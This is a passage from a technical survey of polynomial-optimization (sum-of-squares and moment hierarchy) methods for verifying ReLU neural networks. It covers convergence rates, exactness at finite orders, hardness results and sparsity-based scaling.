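Raising the order never worsens a bound, and Putinar's theorem guarantees that the bounds converge to the true maximum for every network with bounded inputs. The theorem does not establish whether some finite order gives the exact value, or how large that order would have to be.

### The convergence theorem and its condition

Putinar's theorem requires the constraints to satisfy the Archimedean condition, which means that for some number N, the polynomial N − ‖z‖² has a certificate built from sums of squares and the constraints. *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets* states the theorem in this form. If F* is the true maximum of F, then for any ε > 0 the polynomial F* + ε − F is strictly positive on the feasible set. It therefore has a certificate at some order, and the bound at that order is at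 most F* + ε, so the bounds converge to F*.

The condition concerns the way the constraints describe the feasible set, and a bounded set can have a description that fails it. Adding the redundant ball constraint R − ‖z‖² ≥ 0 settles the matter at once. A ReLU network on a box passes even without the extra constraint, because of the identity

v² − y² = (v − y)² − 2y(y − v).

The right-hand side is a square plus a multiple of the ReLU equation, so it certifies that y² is at most v². Since v is an affine function of the previous layer, a further sum of squares bounds v² by the squares of that layer's outputs. Repeating the step leads back to the inputs, where the box constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 finishes the argument. If the box comes as the two linear inequalities 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0, the quadratic one follows from

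1 − x² = ½[(1 + x)²(1 − x) + (1 − x)²(1 + x)].

The products here have degree 3, so this derivation becomes available only at order 2.

### Reaching the exact value at a finite order

Convergence in the limit is compatible with never arriving. For most polynomial problems, however, the hierarchy does arrive: *An effective version of Schmüdgen's Positivstellensatz for the hypercube* (2021) recalls that bounds of Putinar's type converge finitely for generic problems. The result is Jiawang Nie's, and it rests on three conditions from nonlinear optimization, which must hold at every maximizer:

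- The gradients of the active constraints (those that hold with equality) are linearly independent.
- Every active inequality has a strictly positive Lagrange multiplier.
- In the directions that the active constraints leave free, the problem curves strictly downward, so that each maximizer is isolated.

"Generic" means that these conditions hold for almost all choices of coefficients when every coefficient up to a given degree can vary freely. The coefficients of ReLU constraints cannot all vary freely, so a generic result does not guarantee that the conditions hold for them.

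When every variable is 1 or −1, finite convergence needs no such conditions. With n variables there are 2ⁿ sign combinations, and F* − F is nonnegative at each of them, so it has a real square root there. Any function on the sign combinations can be written as a polynomial of degree at most n, so some such polynomial q equals this square root at every combination. Then q² agrees with F* − F at all of them, and the difference of the two is a combination of the equations zᵢ² − 1 = 0. Order n is therefore always exact. This guarantee is of little practical use, because the moment matrix at order n has 2ⁿ rows, one for each combination that a brute-force search would visit. The sign form of the running network has four variables, so the argument guarantees exactness at order 4, although order 2 is already exact. The binary networks of Yang and colleagues have hidden units of this kind but may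 have continuous inputs, which the argument does not cover.

### How fast the bounds converge

The best rates are for maximizing a polynomial over the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, and some verification problems have this form. For example, in the sign version of the running network, the objective x₁ + f/2 is linear in each variable separately, so its maximum over the box [−1, 1]⁴ is reached at a corner and equals the network's maximum.

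Lorenzo Baldi and Lucas Slot had shown that the error on the box shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the order. Gribling, de Klerk and Vera (2026), in *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube*, improved this to (log d)³/d², with explicit constants. For a polynomial F of degree k in n variables, the order-d bound exceeds the maximum by at most

70,458 · n³k² · ‖F‖ · (log₂ d)³/d²,

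where ‖F‖ is the sum of the absolute values of F's coefficients in the basis of Chebyshev polynomials. The guarantee takes effect once d/log₂ d is at least 540n²k², for orders d that are multiples of n.

With 100 variables and a quadratic objective, the theorem applies only when the order exceeds about 600 million, and the bound is then within about 2% of ‖F‖. The moment matrix at that order has more than 10⁷⁰⁰ rows. A verification problem with hundreds of undetermined units is even larger, so the rate gives no usable information about the orders that a computer can handle.

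The true convergence may be much faster than the proven rate. In the slowest known example on the box, the error shrinks like 1/d⁸, and Gribling and colleagues note that no known case converges as slowly as 1/d². Their method cannot give a much better bound, because it approximates a nonnegative polynomial by a sum of squares alone, without using the box constraints. For 1 − x², any such approximation has an error of at least a constant times 1/d².

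For networks in the ordinary ReLU encoding, the feasible set is a bent surface inside a box, and the guarantees are weaker. They depend on the Łojasiewicz exponent L, defined so that a point's distance from the feasible set, raised to the power L, is at most a constant times the amount by which the point violates the constraints. *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets* proves that a degree of order (1/ε)^(2L) suffices for an error of ε, where the best earlier exponent was 7L + 3. According to Gribling and colleagues, the improved rate on the box makes the error at degree d fall like 1/d^(1/L), up to logarithmic factors.

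L equals 1 under common regularity assumptions, but a ReLU violates them at its kink. The point v = 0, y = δ satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v, but violates y(y − v) = 0 by only δ². Its distance from the ReLU graph is δ/√2, which is much larger than δ² when δ is small. So L is at least 2, and the guaranteed error for a ReLU network falls no faster than about 1/√d.

### A bound that no order attains

The running network shows that the limit can stay out of reach at every order. Take its original encoding, with the constraints yᵢ ≥ 0, yᵢ ≥ vᵢ, yᵢ(yᵢ − vᵢ) = 0 and 1 − xᵢ² ≥ 0. Suppose that some certificate proved the exact bound:

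2 − y₁ − y₂ = σ₀ + Σⱼ σⱼgⱼ + Σₖ τₖhₖ.

The point x = (1, 1 + ε), y = (2 + ε, 0) lies just outside the box for small ε > 0. There v₁ = 2 + ε and v₂ = −ε, so the ReLU equations and inequalities hold for both units. The only violated constraint is 1 − x₂² ≥ 0, whose left side equals −2ε − ε². The left side of the identity is −ε, and every term on the right is nonnegative except the one that contains 1 − x₂². That term must therefore be at most −ε, so its multiplier σ must be at least 1/(2 + ε). Letting ε go to zero gives σ ≥ ½ at the corner x = (1, 1), y = (2, 0).

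Every point on the edge x₁ = 1 inside the box is a maximizer, so the left-hand side is zero there. The terms on the right are all nonnegative at feasible points, so each must also be zero along the edge. Since 1 − x₂² is strictly positive between the two ends of the edge, σ must be zero there. By continuity, σ is also zero at the corner, which contradicts the requirement that it be at least ½ there, so no such certificate exists at any degree.

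In this encoding, the bound is strictly above 2 at every order, even though it converges to 2. The two ReLU equations generate every polynomial that vanishes on the feasible set, and one can show from this that the polynomials with a certificate of a given order form a closed set. If certificates of a single order proved 2 + ε for every ε > 0, there would therefore be a certificate of that order for 2 itself, and none exists.

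Adding the usual constraints to tighten the encoding does not help. The upper limits on hidden units and the upper sides of the ReLU triangles are all slack along the interior of the edge, so their multipliers vanish at the corner too. Adding products of constraints does not help either. If a product is slack on the edge, its multiplier vanishes, and if it is zero along the whole edge, the outside point violates it by at most a multiple of ε², which is too small to account for −ε.

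Sign variables remove the obstacle. Write yᵢ = vᵢ(1 + sᵢ)/2 with sᵢ equal to 1 or −1, and let x range over the whole box. As before, f = s₁(x₁ + x₂) + s₂(x₁ − x₂), and the following identity proves the bound:

2 − x₁ − f/2 = ½(2 + s₁ + s₂)(1 − x₁) + ½(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)
 + ¼(1 + s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − x₂) + ¼(1 − s₁)(1 + s₂)(1 + x₂).

Substituting the four sign combinations confirms it. When each sᵢ² equals 1, every multiplier is a sum of squares (¼(1 + s₁)(1 − s₂), for example, equals its own square), so the result is a certificate of order 3. At the corner x = (1, 1), the second unit receives v₂ = 0, so s₂ can take either value, and one point of the ReLU encoding becomes two. The multiplier of 1 − x₂ is 0 at s = (1, 1), where the edge of maximizers ends, and 1 at s = (1, −1), whereas in the original encoding it could take only one value at this corner.

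This is consistent with Nie's theorem, because the running network has a continuum of maximizers, so none of them is isolated and the third condition fails. Genericity is also a poor guide to ReLU networks in general. The gradient of y(y − v) is zero at v = y = 0, so the first condition fails at every maximizer that puts a unit exactly at its kink. Such maximizers don't require special weights. For example, the function x − 3ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] has its maximum at the kink x = 0, and the maximum stays at the kink after any small change to the weights. The bound is still exact at order 1, since 0 − (x − 3y) = 2y + (y − x), so Nie's conditions are sufficient for finite convergence but not necessary.

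The lack of exactness makes little practical difference to a verifier, because some finite order of the hierarchy proves F ≤ 2.01, and a property that holds with a margin can be proved without the exact maximum. The example matters more as a warning about theorems that guarantee exactness, since the same kind of problem can arise in networks with a single unit.

### Exactness at the first order

Azuma and colleagues (2025) treated three cases of one-layer networks: a single unit, an input set in the shape of a ball or ellipsoid, and a box with a diagonal weight matrix. Geometrically, the first-order relaxation is exact when it has an optimal solution whose vectors all lie along the direction that represents the constant 1. To find such a solution, they split the problem into two stages, first choosing the output vectors and then the closest input vectors compatible with them.

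For a single unit whose input v ranges over an interval, they prove exactness when the midpoint of the interval is at least zero. The condition is necessary for some intervals. Let v range over [−5, 1], so that the true maximum of y = ReLU(v) is 1. The constraint (v + 5)(1 − v) ≥ 0 gives P[v²] ≤ 5 − 4P[v], and the argument used for the running network then gives

P[y] ≤ ½P[v] + ½√(5 − 4P[v]).

The right side is largest at P[v] = ¼, where it equals 9/8. A matrix of pseudo-moments attains this value, so the first-order bound is 9/8 = 1.125. When the midpoint is nonnegative, the corresponding expression increases with P[v], so the solution is at the upper end of the interval and the bound is exact.

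Order 2 removes the restriction on the midpoint. With h = y(y − v),

1 − y = (1 − y)² + (1 − y)²·y + y²(1 − v) − y·h.

This identity uses only y ≥ 0, v ≤ 1 and the ReLU equation, so it proves y ≤ 1 regardless of the lower limit of v. Rescaling extends the proof to any other positive upper limit. The first order lacks the multiplier y², which applies the constraint v ≤ 1 only where the unit is active.

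For ball-shaped inputs, the 2025 paper states that the first-order relaxation of a one-layer network has a rank-one solution for all weights and biases. This is true of some networks but not all. An interval is a one-dimensional ball, so the example on [−5, 1] contradicts the claim. Exactness can also fail without negative biases. One such network sums the outputs of three units without biases on the unit disc, with weight vectors of length 1 that point 120° apart. Its true maximum is 1. If a fictitious input has mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates, each with second moment ½, then each output can be set to vᵢ/2 + 1/(2√2), where vᵢ is the unit's weighted input. These values pass every first-order test and total 3/(2√2), about 1.06. The proof has a gap where it projects the output vectors onto a single direction while holding fixed some coefficients that depend on those vectors.

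If the input set is a box and the weight matrix is diagonal, each unit depends only on its own input. The problem then splits into separate one-unit problems, and the bound is exact whenever the one-unit bounds are.

### Exactness at the second order for pairs of units

In 2026 Azuma and colleagues extended the diagonal case to networks in which units may interact in pairs. They consider one hidden layer on a box and first remove every unit whose state interval arithmetic determines. The remaining, undecided units form the vertices of an input-sharing graph, with an edge between two units if some input has a nonzero weight in both. A diagonal weight matrix gives a graph without edges. The new theorem states that a second-order relaxation is exact under these conditions:

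- The graph is a matching, meaning that each undecided unit shares inputs with at most one other.
- In each pair, the shared inputs affect both units through a single combination t. Equivalently, the two weight vectors, restricted to the shared inputs, are parallel or one of them is zero. The paper calls this shared rank at most one.
- Whatever values the shared inputs take, the private inputs of each unit in the pair can still make its input either negative or positive. A pair that meets this condition and the previous one is a regular rank-one edge.
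- The objective may contain inputs directly, because units that are always active pass them on. In each pair, such terms must be proportional to the combinations of private and shared inputs that the units themselves receive. This is the reduced-objective condition.
- Each undecided unit without a partner satisfies the conditions of the earlier one-unit results.

The relaxation uses separate certificates for the pairs and the single units instead of one certificate in all the variables. Since the components of a matching share no variables, the maximum of the whole problem is the sum of the components' maxima, and the certificates can be added together.

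The main step is proving exactness for one pair. For any fixed t, the two units depend on different private inputs, so they vary independently. If t is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the convex hull of each unit's graph at either endpoint is the familiar triangle, and the pair's hull there is a product of two triangles. The paper shows that convex combinations of points from these two products form the exact convex hull of the whole pair. This hull is a polytope, and each of its defining inequalities involves t and only one of the two units. By Farkas' lemma, any valid linear bound on a polytope is a nonnegative combination of its defining inequalities. So it is enough to certify each one-unit inequality at order 2, combine the certificates with the same weights, and substitute the original variables, which leaves the degrees unchanged.

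For that last step the paper relies on its one-unit results from 2025. Those results concern objectives that contain only the unit's output, while the inequalities here also contain inputs. Input terms can rule out an exact certificate, as ReLU(u₁ + u₂) − u₁ on [−1, 1]² shows. This network has one undecided unit, and the objective's maximum is 1, attained along the whole edge u₂ = 1. Just outside the box, at u = (−1 − ε, 1), the unit outputs 0 and the objective is 1 + ε, although only the constraint u₁ ≥ −1 is violated. The argument used for the running network then applies unchanged, so no order has an exact certificate. As worded, the theorem restricts input terms for pairs but not for single units, where it needs a further condition. For pairs, the third condition keeps both units away from their kinks at the ends of their private ranges, which excludes this particular obstruction.

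The paper's appendix works through a small case. Four inputs range over [−1, 1], and the hidden units receive

v₁ = u₁/2 + u₂, v₂ = −u₁/2 + u₃, v₃ = u₄, v₄ = u₂ + 2.

The network outputs y₁ + 2y₂ − y₃ + y₄. Unit 4 is always active because its input is at least 1, so it contributes u₂ + 2. Units 1 and 2 share the input u₁, and unit 3 shares no input with either. The shared input moves v₁ and v₂ by at most ½, and the private inputs move them by up to 1, so v₁ and v₂ can each take either sign for every value of u₁. The u₂ term from unit 4 is the private input of unit 1, as the reduced-objective condition requires.

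With u₂ = u₃ = 1, the pair contributes 4 − u₁/2, which is largest at u₁ = −1. The constant is 2 and unit 3 outputs zero, so the maximum is 13/2, attained at u = (−1, 1, 1, −1). A semidefinite solver found an order-2 certificate for the pair, and the coefficients on its two sides agreed to within 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The theorem does not cover the running network. Its weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are not parallel, so the shared rank is 2, and neither unit has a private input. Ordinary trained networks are much further from meeting the theorem's conditions, because in a fully connected layer every undecided unit shares all its inputs with every other. Azuma and colleagues list larger tree-like graphs, graphs with cycles and pairs of shared rank 2 as open problems. The running network is a partial answer to the rank 2 problem, since no finite order of the ordinary ReLU encoding is exact for its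 pair.

### Why no fixed order works for all networks

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and a single hidden layer is enough to make even rough estimates of the maximum hard. One can see this by encoding a classical graph problem. An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. For a graph with n vertices, let each xᵢ range over [0, 1] and define

G(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ − Σ ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) − n Σᵢ (xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)),

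where the middle sum runs over the edges ij. The last bracket equals the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, so it penalizes values strictly between 0 and 1. As a function of any one coordinate, G decreases up to ½ and increases afterwards, so its maximum lies at a point where every coordinate is 0 or 1. Such a point selects a set of vertices, and G equals the number of selected vertices minus the number of edges between them. Deleting one end of each such edge leaves an independent set that is at least as large as this difference. The maximum of G is therefore the size of the largest independent set.

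David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to estimate this size within a factor of n^(1−ε). A relaxation of fixed order has size polynomial in n and can be solved in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, each order has networks for which its bound exceeds the true maximum by a factor of almost n. The same is true of any other method that runs in polynomial time, including relaxations with extra constraints. By comparison, the trivial bound of n is off by at most a factor of n.

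The reduction needs output weights of both signs. Networks that add up absolute values behave better. Since ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) = |v|, a hidden layer with 2m units can compute

H(x) = |a₁·x| + … + |aₘ·x|.

On the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, the maximum of H equals the largest value of Σ sᵢaᵢⱼxⱼ over all choices of signs sᵢ and xⱼ. This maximum is also H's Lipschitz constant when the change in the input is measured by its largest coordinate. The first-order relaxation replaces each xⱼ with a vector of length at most 1 and each absolute value with the length of the corresponding combination of vectors. Alexander Grothendieck proved in the 1950s that this replacement raises the maximum by at most a constant factor, for matrices of any size. The smallest such factor, Grothendieck's constant K, lies between 1.67 and 1.79. Even the lowest-order bound for these networks is therefore at most K times the true maximum.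 In the running network, the first-order bound of 2√2 on f is 1.41 times the true maximum. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (2022) uses Grothendieck's inequality to study Lipschitz constants.

For years, whether a higher fixed order could improve on the factor K depended on the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each variable takes one of k labels, and each constraint on a pair of variables makes each label of one compatible with exactly one label of the other. The conjecture states that, for every small ε and a suitably large k, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from those in which none satisfies more than a fraction ε. In *Towards Computing the Grothendieck Constant* (2009), Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer showed that, if the conjecture is true, approximating the sign problem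 above within any factor smaller than K is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes a proof of the conjecture that OpenAI released that month.

If P ≠ NP, then for every fixed order d and every ε > 0 there is a network of the form H whose order-d bound is more than K − ε times its true maximum. The order-1 bound is never more than K times the true maximum, so raising the order to 2 or 10 does not improve the worst-case factor for this class. The proof of the conjecture does not remove the assumption that P ≠ NP. The result also covers only orders that stay fixed as networks grow. If the order increases with the number of variables, even slowly, the running time is no longer polynomial, and P ≠ NP alone does not rule out better bounds.

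The hardness results don't establish how tight low-order bounds are on a particular trained network, which has to be tested empirically. They show that networks with loose bounds exist at arbitrarily large sizes, but the weights of these networks encode a combinatorial puzzle, and there is no evident reason for training to produce such weights. The results also measure error as a ratio to a positive maximum, while a verifier only needs to know whether the largest margin is below zero. A loose bound is enough if the largest margin is far below zero, but even a bound within 1% can fail if it is close to zero.

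## Growth in size and the splitting of variables into cliques

On real networks the full hierarchy can rarely be tested beyond order 1, because the number of monomials grows too fast.

### How fast the matrices grow

The order-d moment matrix in n variables has one row and one column for each monomial of degree at most d, so its side is C(n+d, d), where C(a, b) = a!/(b!(a−b)!). It contains C(n+2d, 2d) different pseudo-moments, counting P[1]. For a fixed order d, the side therefore grows like nᵈ and the number of pseudo-moments like n²ᵈ.

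| Variables | Side, order 1 | Side, order 2 | Moments, order 2 | Side, order 3 | Moments, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 1,001 | 286 | 8,008 |
| 20 | 21 | 231 | 10,626 | 1,771 | 230,230 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 4,598,126 | 176,851 | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| 1,284 | 1,285 | 826,255 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row describes an MNIST classifier that Chen and colleagues used in their experiments. The network is small by current standards, with 784 inputs, one per pixel, and a single hidden layer of 500 units. At order 1 its moment matrix has side 1,285, which solvers can handle. At order 2 the side is 826,255, and storing the matrix in double precision takes about 5.5 terabytes.

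Solving time is a bigger problem than storage. Magron and Wang note that the time to solve a semidefinite program to a given accuracy grows faster than the cube of the number of variables, which here are the moments. Going from order 1 to order 2 multiplies the number of moments by about 138,000, so by this estimate it multiplies the time by more than 10¹⁵. Interval arithmetic can determine the state of some units, but fixing those units does not make the computation feasible, because the 784 pixels alone give an order-2 moment matrix with 308,505 rows.

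### From a graph of variables to small blocks

Most pairs of variables in a deep network never meet. A unit in the fifth layer has no direct relation to a pixel, so a certificate may not need any monomial that contains both. Correlative sparsity is the name for this kind of structure. Magron and Wang credit the hierarchy that exploits it to Hayato Waki and colleagues, who published it in 2006. The construction has five steps:

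1. Draw a graph with one vertex per variable. Join two variables if they occur together in a term of the objective, or if they occur anywhere in the same constraint, even in different terms.
2. Look for cycles of four or more vertices that have no chord, meaning no edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. Add edges until every such cycle has a chord. The result is a chordal extension of the graph.
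3. List the maximal cliques of the extended graph. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it.
4. Give each clique its own order-d moment matrix, using only monomials in the variables of that clique. Assign each constraint to a clique that contains all its variables, and build its localizing matrix from the same variables.
5. Make the blocks agree on their overlaps. If all the variables of a monomial lie in two cliques, the monomial must have the same pseudo-moment in both.

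Step 1 has a stricter rule for constraints than for the objective because constraints have multipliers. From order 2 onward, the multiplier of a quadratic constraint can contain any variable in the clique, so the constraint's own variables may be multiplied together in any combination. At order 1, every inequality has a constant multiplier, and for quadratic constraints like those of a ReLU or sign unit, only variables that share a term need to be joined. The first-order graph can therefore have fewer edges, which is important for networks.

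A graph usually has many chordal extensions. Finding the one whose largest clique is smallest is NP-complete, so software uses heuristics. Once the graph is chordal, an algorithm can list the maximal cliques in time proportional to the number of vertices and edges.

With p cliques of at most τ variables each, each moment matrix has at most C(τ+d, d) rows and columns, and the certificate has at most p·C(τ+2d, 2d) coefficients to match. The size of the problem therefore depends mainly on τ. Magron and Wang consider the method practical for several hundred variables if the largest clique has about ten or fewer. The savings are modest on small problems. In their example with six variables and cliques of two, four and four, the number of equations falls from 210 to 155 at order 2, with no change in the bound, and from 924 to 448 at order 3.

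### The running network in two blocks

In its ±1 form, the problem for the running network is to maximize x₁ + f/2 with f = s₁(x₁ + x₂) + s₂(x₁ − x₂). The only products in the objective are s₁x₁, s₁x₂, s₂x₁ and s₂x₂, and each constraint involves a single variable, so the graph is the 4-cycle s₁–x₁–s₂–x₂–s₁, which has no chord. Adding the chord x₁–x₂ produces two cliques, {s₁, x₁, x₂} and {s₂, x₁, x₂}.

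Replacing every square with 1 leaves each clique with seven monomials of degree at most 2: the constant, three variables and three pairwise products. Two 7×7 blocks replace the 11×11 matrix of the full second-order relaxation, reducing the number of unknown pseudo-moments from 15 to 11. The blocks share the pseudo-moments of x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂.

The earlier certificate of the exact bound contained the square (2 − f)², which needs s₁ and s₂ in the same block. Another certificate keeps them apart. Let

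q = (1 − s₁x₁)(1 − s₁x₂) = 1 − s₁x₁ − s₁x₂ + x₁x₂,
r = (1 − s₂x₁)(1 + s₂x₂) = 1 − s₂x₁ + s₂x₂ − x₁x₂.

Each factor is either 0 or 2, so q and r are either 0 or 4, and therefore q² = 4q and r² = 4r. The terms in x₁x₂ cancel in the sum, which leaves q + r = 2 − f. It follows that

2 − x₁ − f/2 = ½(1 − x₁)² + ⅛q² + ⅛r².

The first square fits in either clique, the second uses only s₁, x₁ and x₂, and the third uses only s₂, x₁ and x₂. The split relaxation is therefore exact at order 2, like the full one.

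The chord is essential to this argument. Since q is nonnegative, s₁x₁ + s₁x₂ is at most 1 + x₁x₂, and since r is nonnegative, s₂x₁ − s₂x₂ is at most 1 − x₁x₂. The product x₁x₂ does not occur in f, but it appears in the two bounds with opposite signs and cancels when they are added.

Suppose we skipped the chordal extension and used the four edges of the cycle as cliques. Let every variable be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and choose the four pairs so that s₁ = x₁, s₁ = x₂, s₂ = x₁ and s₂ = −x₂. Each pair has a valid distribution, and the pairs agree on the distribution of each variable they share. Together they give f = 4, although the first three equations imply s₂ = x₂, which contradicts the fourth. The pairwise relaxation would therefore bound f by 4 at every order, whereas the true maximum is 2 and even the first-order relaxation gives 2.83.

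In the original ReLU encoding, the chord between x₁ and x₂ is already present from order 2 onward because the constraint y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ contains both inputs. The cliques are {x₁, x₂, y₁} and {x₁, x₂, y₂}.

### What the splitting preserves

The four pairs violate the running intersection property. This property requires an ordering of the cliques in which each clique's overlap with the union of the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier clique. Whichever pair comes last, both its variables appear in earlier pairs, but no single earlier pair contains both. The maximal cliques of a connected graph have such an ordering exactly when the graph is chordal, which is the reason for step 2.

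Real distributions on cliques with this property can always be combined into one distribution over all the variables that reproduces the distribution on every clique. The construction draws the first clique's variables from that clique's distribution, then goes through the other cliques in order. For each one, it draws the remaining variables from the clique's own distribution, conditional on the values of the variables shared with earlier cliques. These shared variables all lie in one earlier clique, and the two cliques' distributions agree on them, so there is no conflict.

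Lasserre used this fact in 2006 to prove that the split hierarchy converges to the true maximum. The theorem requires a ball constraint for each clique, Nₖ − Σzᵢ² ≥ 0, where the sum is over the clique's variables and the constant Nₖ again comes from interval arithmetic. A single ball constraint on all the variables would join every pair of them and destroy the sparsity.

At order 1, the splitting does not weaken the bound. Robert Grone and colleagues proved in 1984 that if a symmetric matrix is specified only at the entries corresponding to the vertices and edges of a chordal graph, the missing entries can be chosen to make the whole matrix positive semidefinite if and only if every clique's block is positive semidefinite. In a first-order relaxation of a quadratic problem, the missing entries represent products of variables that appear in neither the objective nor the constraints. Any solution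 of the split problem therefore extends to a solution of the full problem with the same value. Yang and colleagues rely on this equality for their binary networks.

At order 2 the argument fails because different entries of the moment matrix can represent the same monomial. With the cliques {x₁, x₂, y₁} and {x₁, x₂, y₂}, the entry in row x₁y₁ and column x₂y₂ lies outside both blocks, as does the entry in row x₂y₁ and column x₁y₂. Both entries represent x₁x₂y₁y₂, so they must be equal in the full relaxation, but a positive semidefinite completion may give them different values. The split bound at a fixed order above 1 can therefore be looser than the full bound, as it is in a numerical example by Magron and Wang.

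The rank test for exactness also becomes stricter when the variables are split into cliques. Each clique's moment matrix must satisfy its own rank condition, and the moment matrix of each overlap between cliques must have rank one. For the running network, the overlap condition fails if the solver returns a mixture of all the optimal corners, because x₂ is 1 at some of them and −1 at others.

### Cliques of layered networks

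*Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) applies the construction to fully connected networks. Each unit's constraints involve that unit and the whole previous layer, and from order 2 onward they join all of these units to one another. Each maximal clique then consists of two whole adjacent layers. A network with ℓ hidden layers has ℓ + 1 such cliques, counting the one formed by the last hidden layer and the outputs. The cliques form a chain, so the running intersection property holds automatically. A constraint linking distant layers would break this property, so Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out some constraints that other verifiers use.

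Splitting the variables into cliques makes the relaxation much smaller for deep, narrow networks. For example, a network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of ten units has 102 variables. With an objective that is linear in the last layer, layer-pair cliques give a largest block of 20 variables, with a moment matrix of side 231, and about 88,000 moments in total. The full second-order relaxation has a matrix of side 5,356 and about 5 million moments. Doubling the number of layers would roughly double the number of blocks without changing their size, while doubling the units per layer would increase the moments in a typical block almost thirteenfold, from 10,626 to 135,751.

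The final clique can be smaller than a pair of whole layers. If the objective is linear, no constraint or term joins two units of the last hidden layer, so each of these units can form its own clique with the layer before it. A network with one hidden layer therefore has one clique per hidden unit, containing that unit and all the inputs.

Eliminating units with a known state can interfere with this structure. Substituting an active unit's linear formula into the next layer's constraints makes those constraints depend directly on variables from the layer before the unit, so in a deep network it may be better to keep the unit as a variable with a linear equation.

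Yang and colleagues obtain smaller cliques for their binary networks by staying at order 1, where variables are linked only if they appear in the same term. Their constraints multiply a unit by units of the previous layer, but never multiply two units of the same layer. With one or two hidden layers, joining the units of the first hidden layer to one another is enough. Each clique then consists of that layer plus one input or one unit of the second hidden layer. For their MNIST networks, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 units, this gives 1,284 blocks of side 502 instead of one block of side 1,785. The number of inputs affects the number of blocks but not their size. With three or more hidden layers, some cliques again contain pairs of adjacent hidden layers, although inputs and last-layer units are still added one at a time.

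These cliques are valid only for the first-order relaxation. At order 2, the constraints of the first hidden layer connect all the inputs to one another, and the constraints of the second hidden layer do the same for all the units of the first. In a fully connected network of the same shape, one clique then has 1,284 variables, and its block has 826,255 rows and columns.

Yang and colleagues also mention using pairs of neurons from adjacent layers as cliques, which takes less computation but, they report, gives much coarser bounds. These pairs fail the running intersection property whenever two neurons in one layer both connect to the same two neurons in the next, because those four connections form the chordless cycle of the running example network. Yang and colleagues incorrectly state that the pairs always satisfy the property.

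### Width as the obstacle

For the 784–500 network, the smallest cliques available at order 2 in the standard encoding contain 784 inputs and one unit. Each of the 500 resulting blocks has 785 variables and side C(787, 2) = 309,291. Together they have about 5.7 × 10¹⁰ distinct moments, half as many as the full relaxation. Chen and colleagues found the same structure when bounding Lipschitz constants, and concluded that the second order of the sparse hierarchy could not be implemented in practice for networks with around a thousand inputs.

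A different encoding can reduce the dependence on the number of inputs. Each unit depends on the inputs only through one weighted sum, which can be built up one pixel at a time, with a new variable for each partial sum. The constraints that define these sums contain at most three variables each. If k units are undecided, one can process the pixels in order and keep track of only the k current partial sums, which gives cliques of k + 2 variables regardless of the number of inputs.

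For 500 undecided units, though, the cliques still have 502 variables and the blocks have side 126,756. With ten undecided units the side is only 91, but there are thousands of blocks, and a brute-force search would check only 1,024 linear cases. The encoding makes clique size depend on the width of the hidden layer instead of the width of the input, and in an image classifier both tend to be large.

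### Convolutional and pruned networks

Each unit in a convolutional layer receives only a small patch of the image, which favours correlative sparsity, but the overlaps between patches enlarge the cliques. With a 28×28 image and one layer of 3×3 filters followed by a linear output, each unit's constraints at order 2 join nine pixels, so the unit adds a clique of ten variables. The overlapping patches link the whole image into a mesh with many long cycles. A chordal extension that sweeps across the image row by row has to keep about two complete rows together, and its cliques contain up to 59 pixels.

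The corresponding block has side 1,830 and nearly 600,000 moments, and there are hundreds of these blocks. The side is far smaller than 309,291, but still too large to be practical. Any other chordal extension would also have large cliques, because the mesh contains a 28×28 grid, and every chordal extension of such a grid has a clique of at least 29 vertices. A second convolutional layer makes the largest clique bigger, because its constraints join all the channels of the first layer. Each channel then adds roughly two more rows of units to that clique.

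Filters that do not overlap give much smaller cliques. If the first layer divides the image into separate 4×4 patches and the output is linear, the largest clique has 17 variables and its block is 171×171.

Pruning, which removes connections from a trained network, helps keep cliques small only if it leaves groups of units with few inputs in common. Two inputs stay joined at order 2 as long as at least one unit uses both. If 90% of the weights between 784 inputs and 500 units are deleted at random, any given pair of inputs still shares at least one unit with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If 99% are deleted, each input is still joined to about 38 others, with no local pattern that would keep the cliques of a chordal extension small. Newton and Papachristodoulou mention pruning as a way to make verification more efficient, but only as future work.

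Yang and colleagues tested the effect of sparse weights at order 1, on binary networks with random weights. With 500 inputs and two layers of 100 units, the sparse relaxation took 795 seconds when every weight was nonzero and 12.5 seconds when each unit had ten nonzero weights. With 1,000 inputs and three such layers, the time fell from 1,765 to 70 seconds, and with four layers from 1,959 to 328. The speedup shrank from a factor of 64 to 25 and then 6, plausibly because random connections through several layers form many long cycles that a chordal extension must fill in. These were first-order relaxations of untrained networks, so they are only indirect evidence about pruned classifiers. At order 2, the stricter rule for constraints would make the cliques even larger.

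## Leaving out monomials, with tests on ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks

Splitting the variables into cliques makes the blocks smaller, but at order 2 each block still has a row for every monomial of degree at most 2 in its clique. Most products of those monomials don't appear in the objective or constraints. For instance, the constraints for a ReLU layer multiply each unit by its inputs but never by another unit of the same layer. Methods based on term sparsity exploit the absence of these products, which can occur even when every pair of variables appears together in some constraint.

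### A graph of monomials

Wang, Magron and Lasserre (2019), in *TSSOS*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Its graph has one vertex for each monomial that indexes a row of the moment matrix, and it grows in passes:

1. Collect the support, which consists of every monomial in the objective or the constraints, plus the squares of all monomials.
2. Join two vertices if the product of their monomials belongs to the support.
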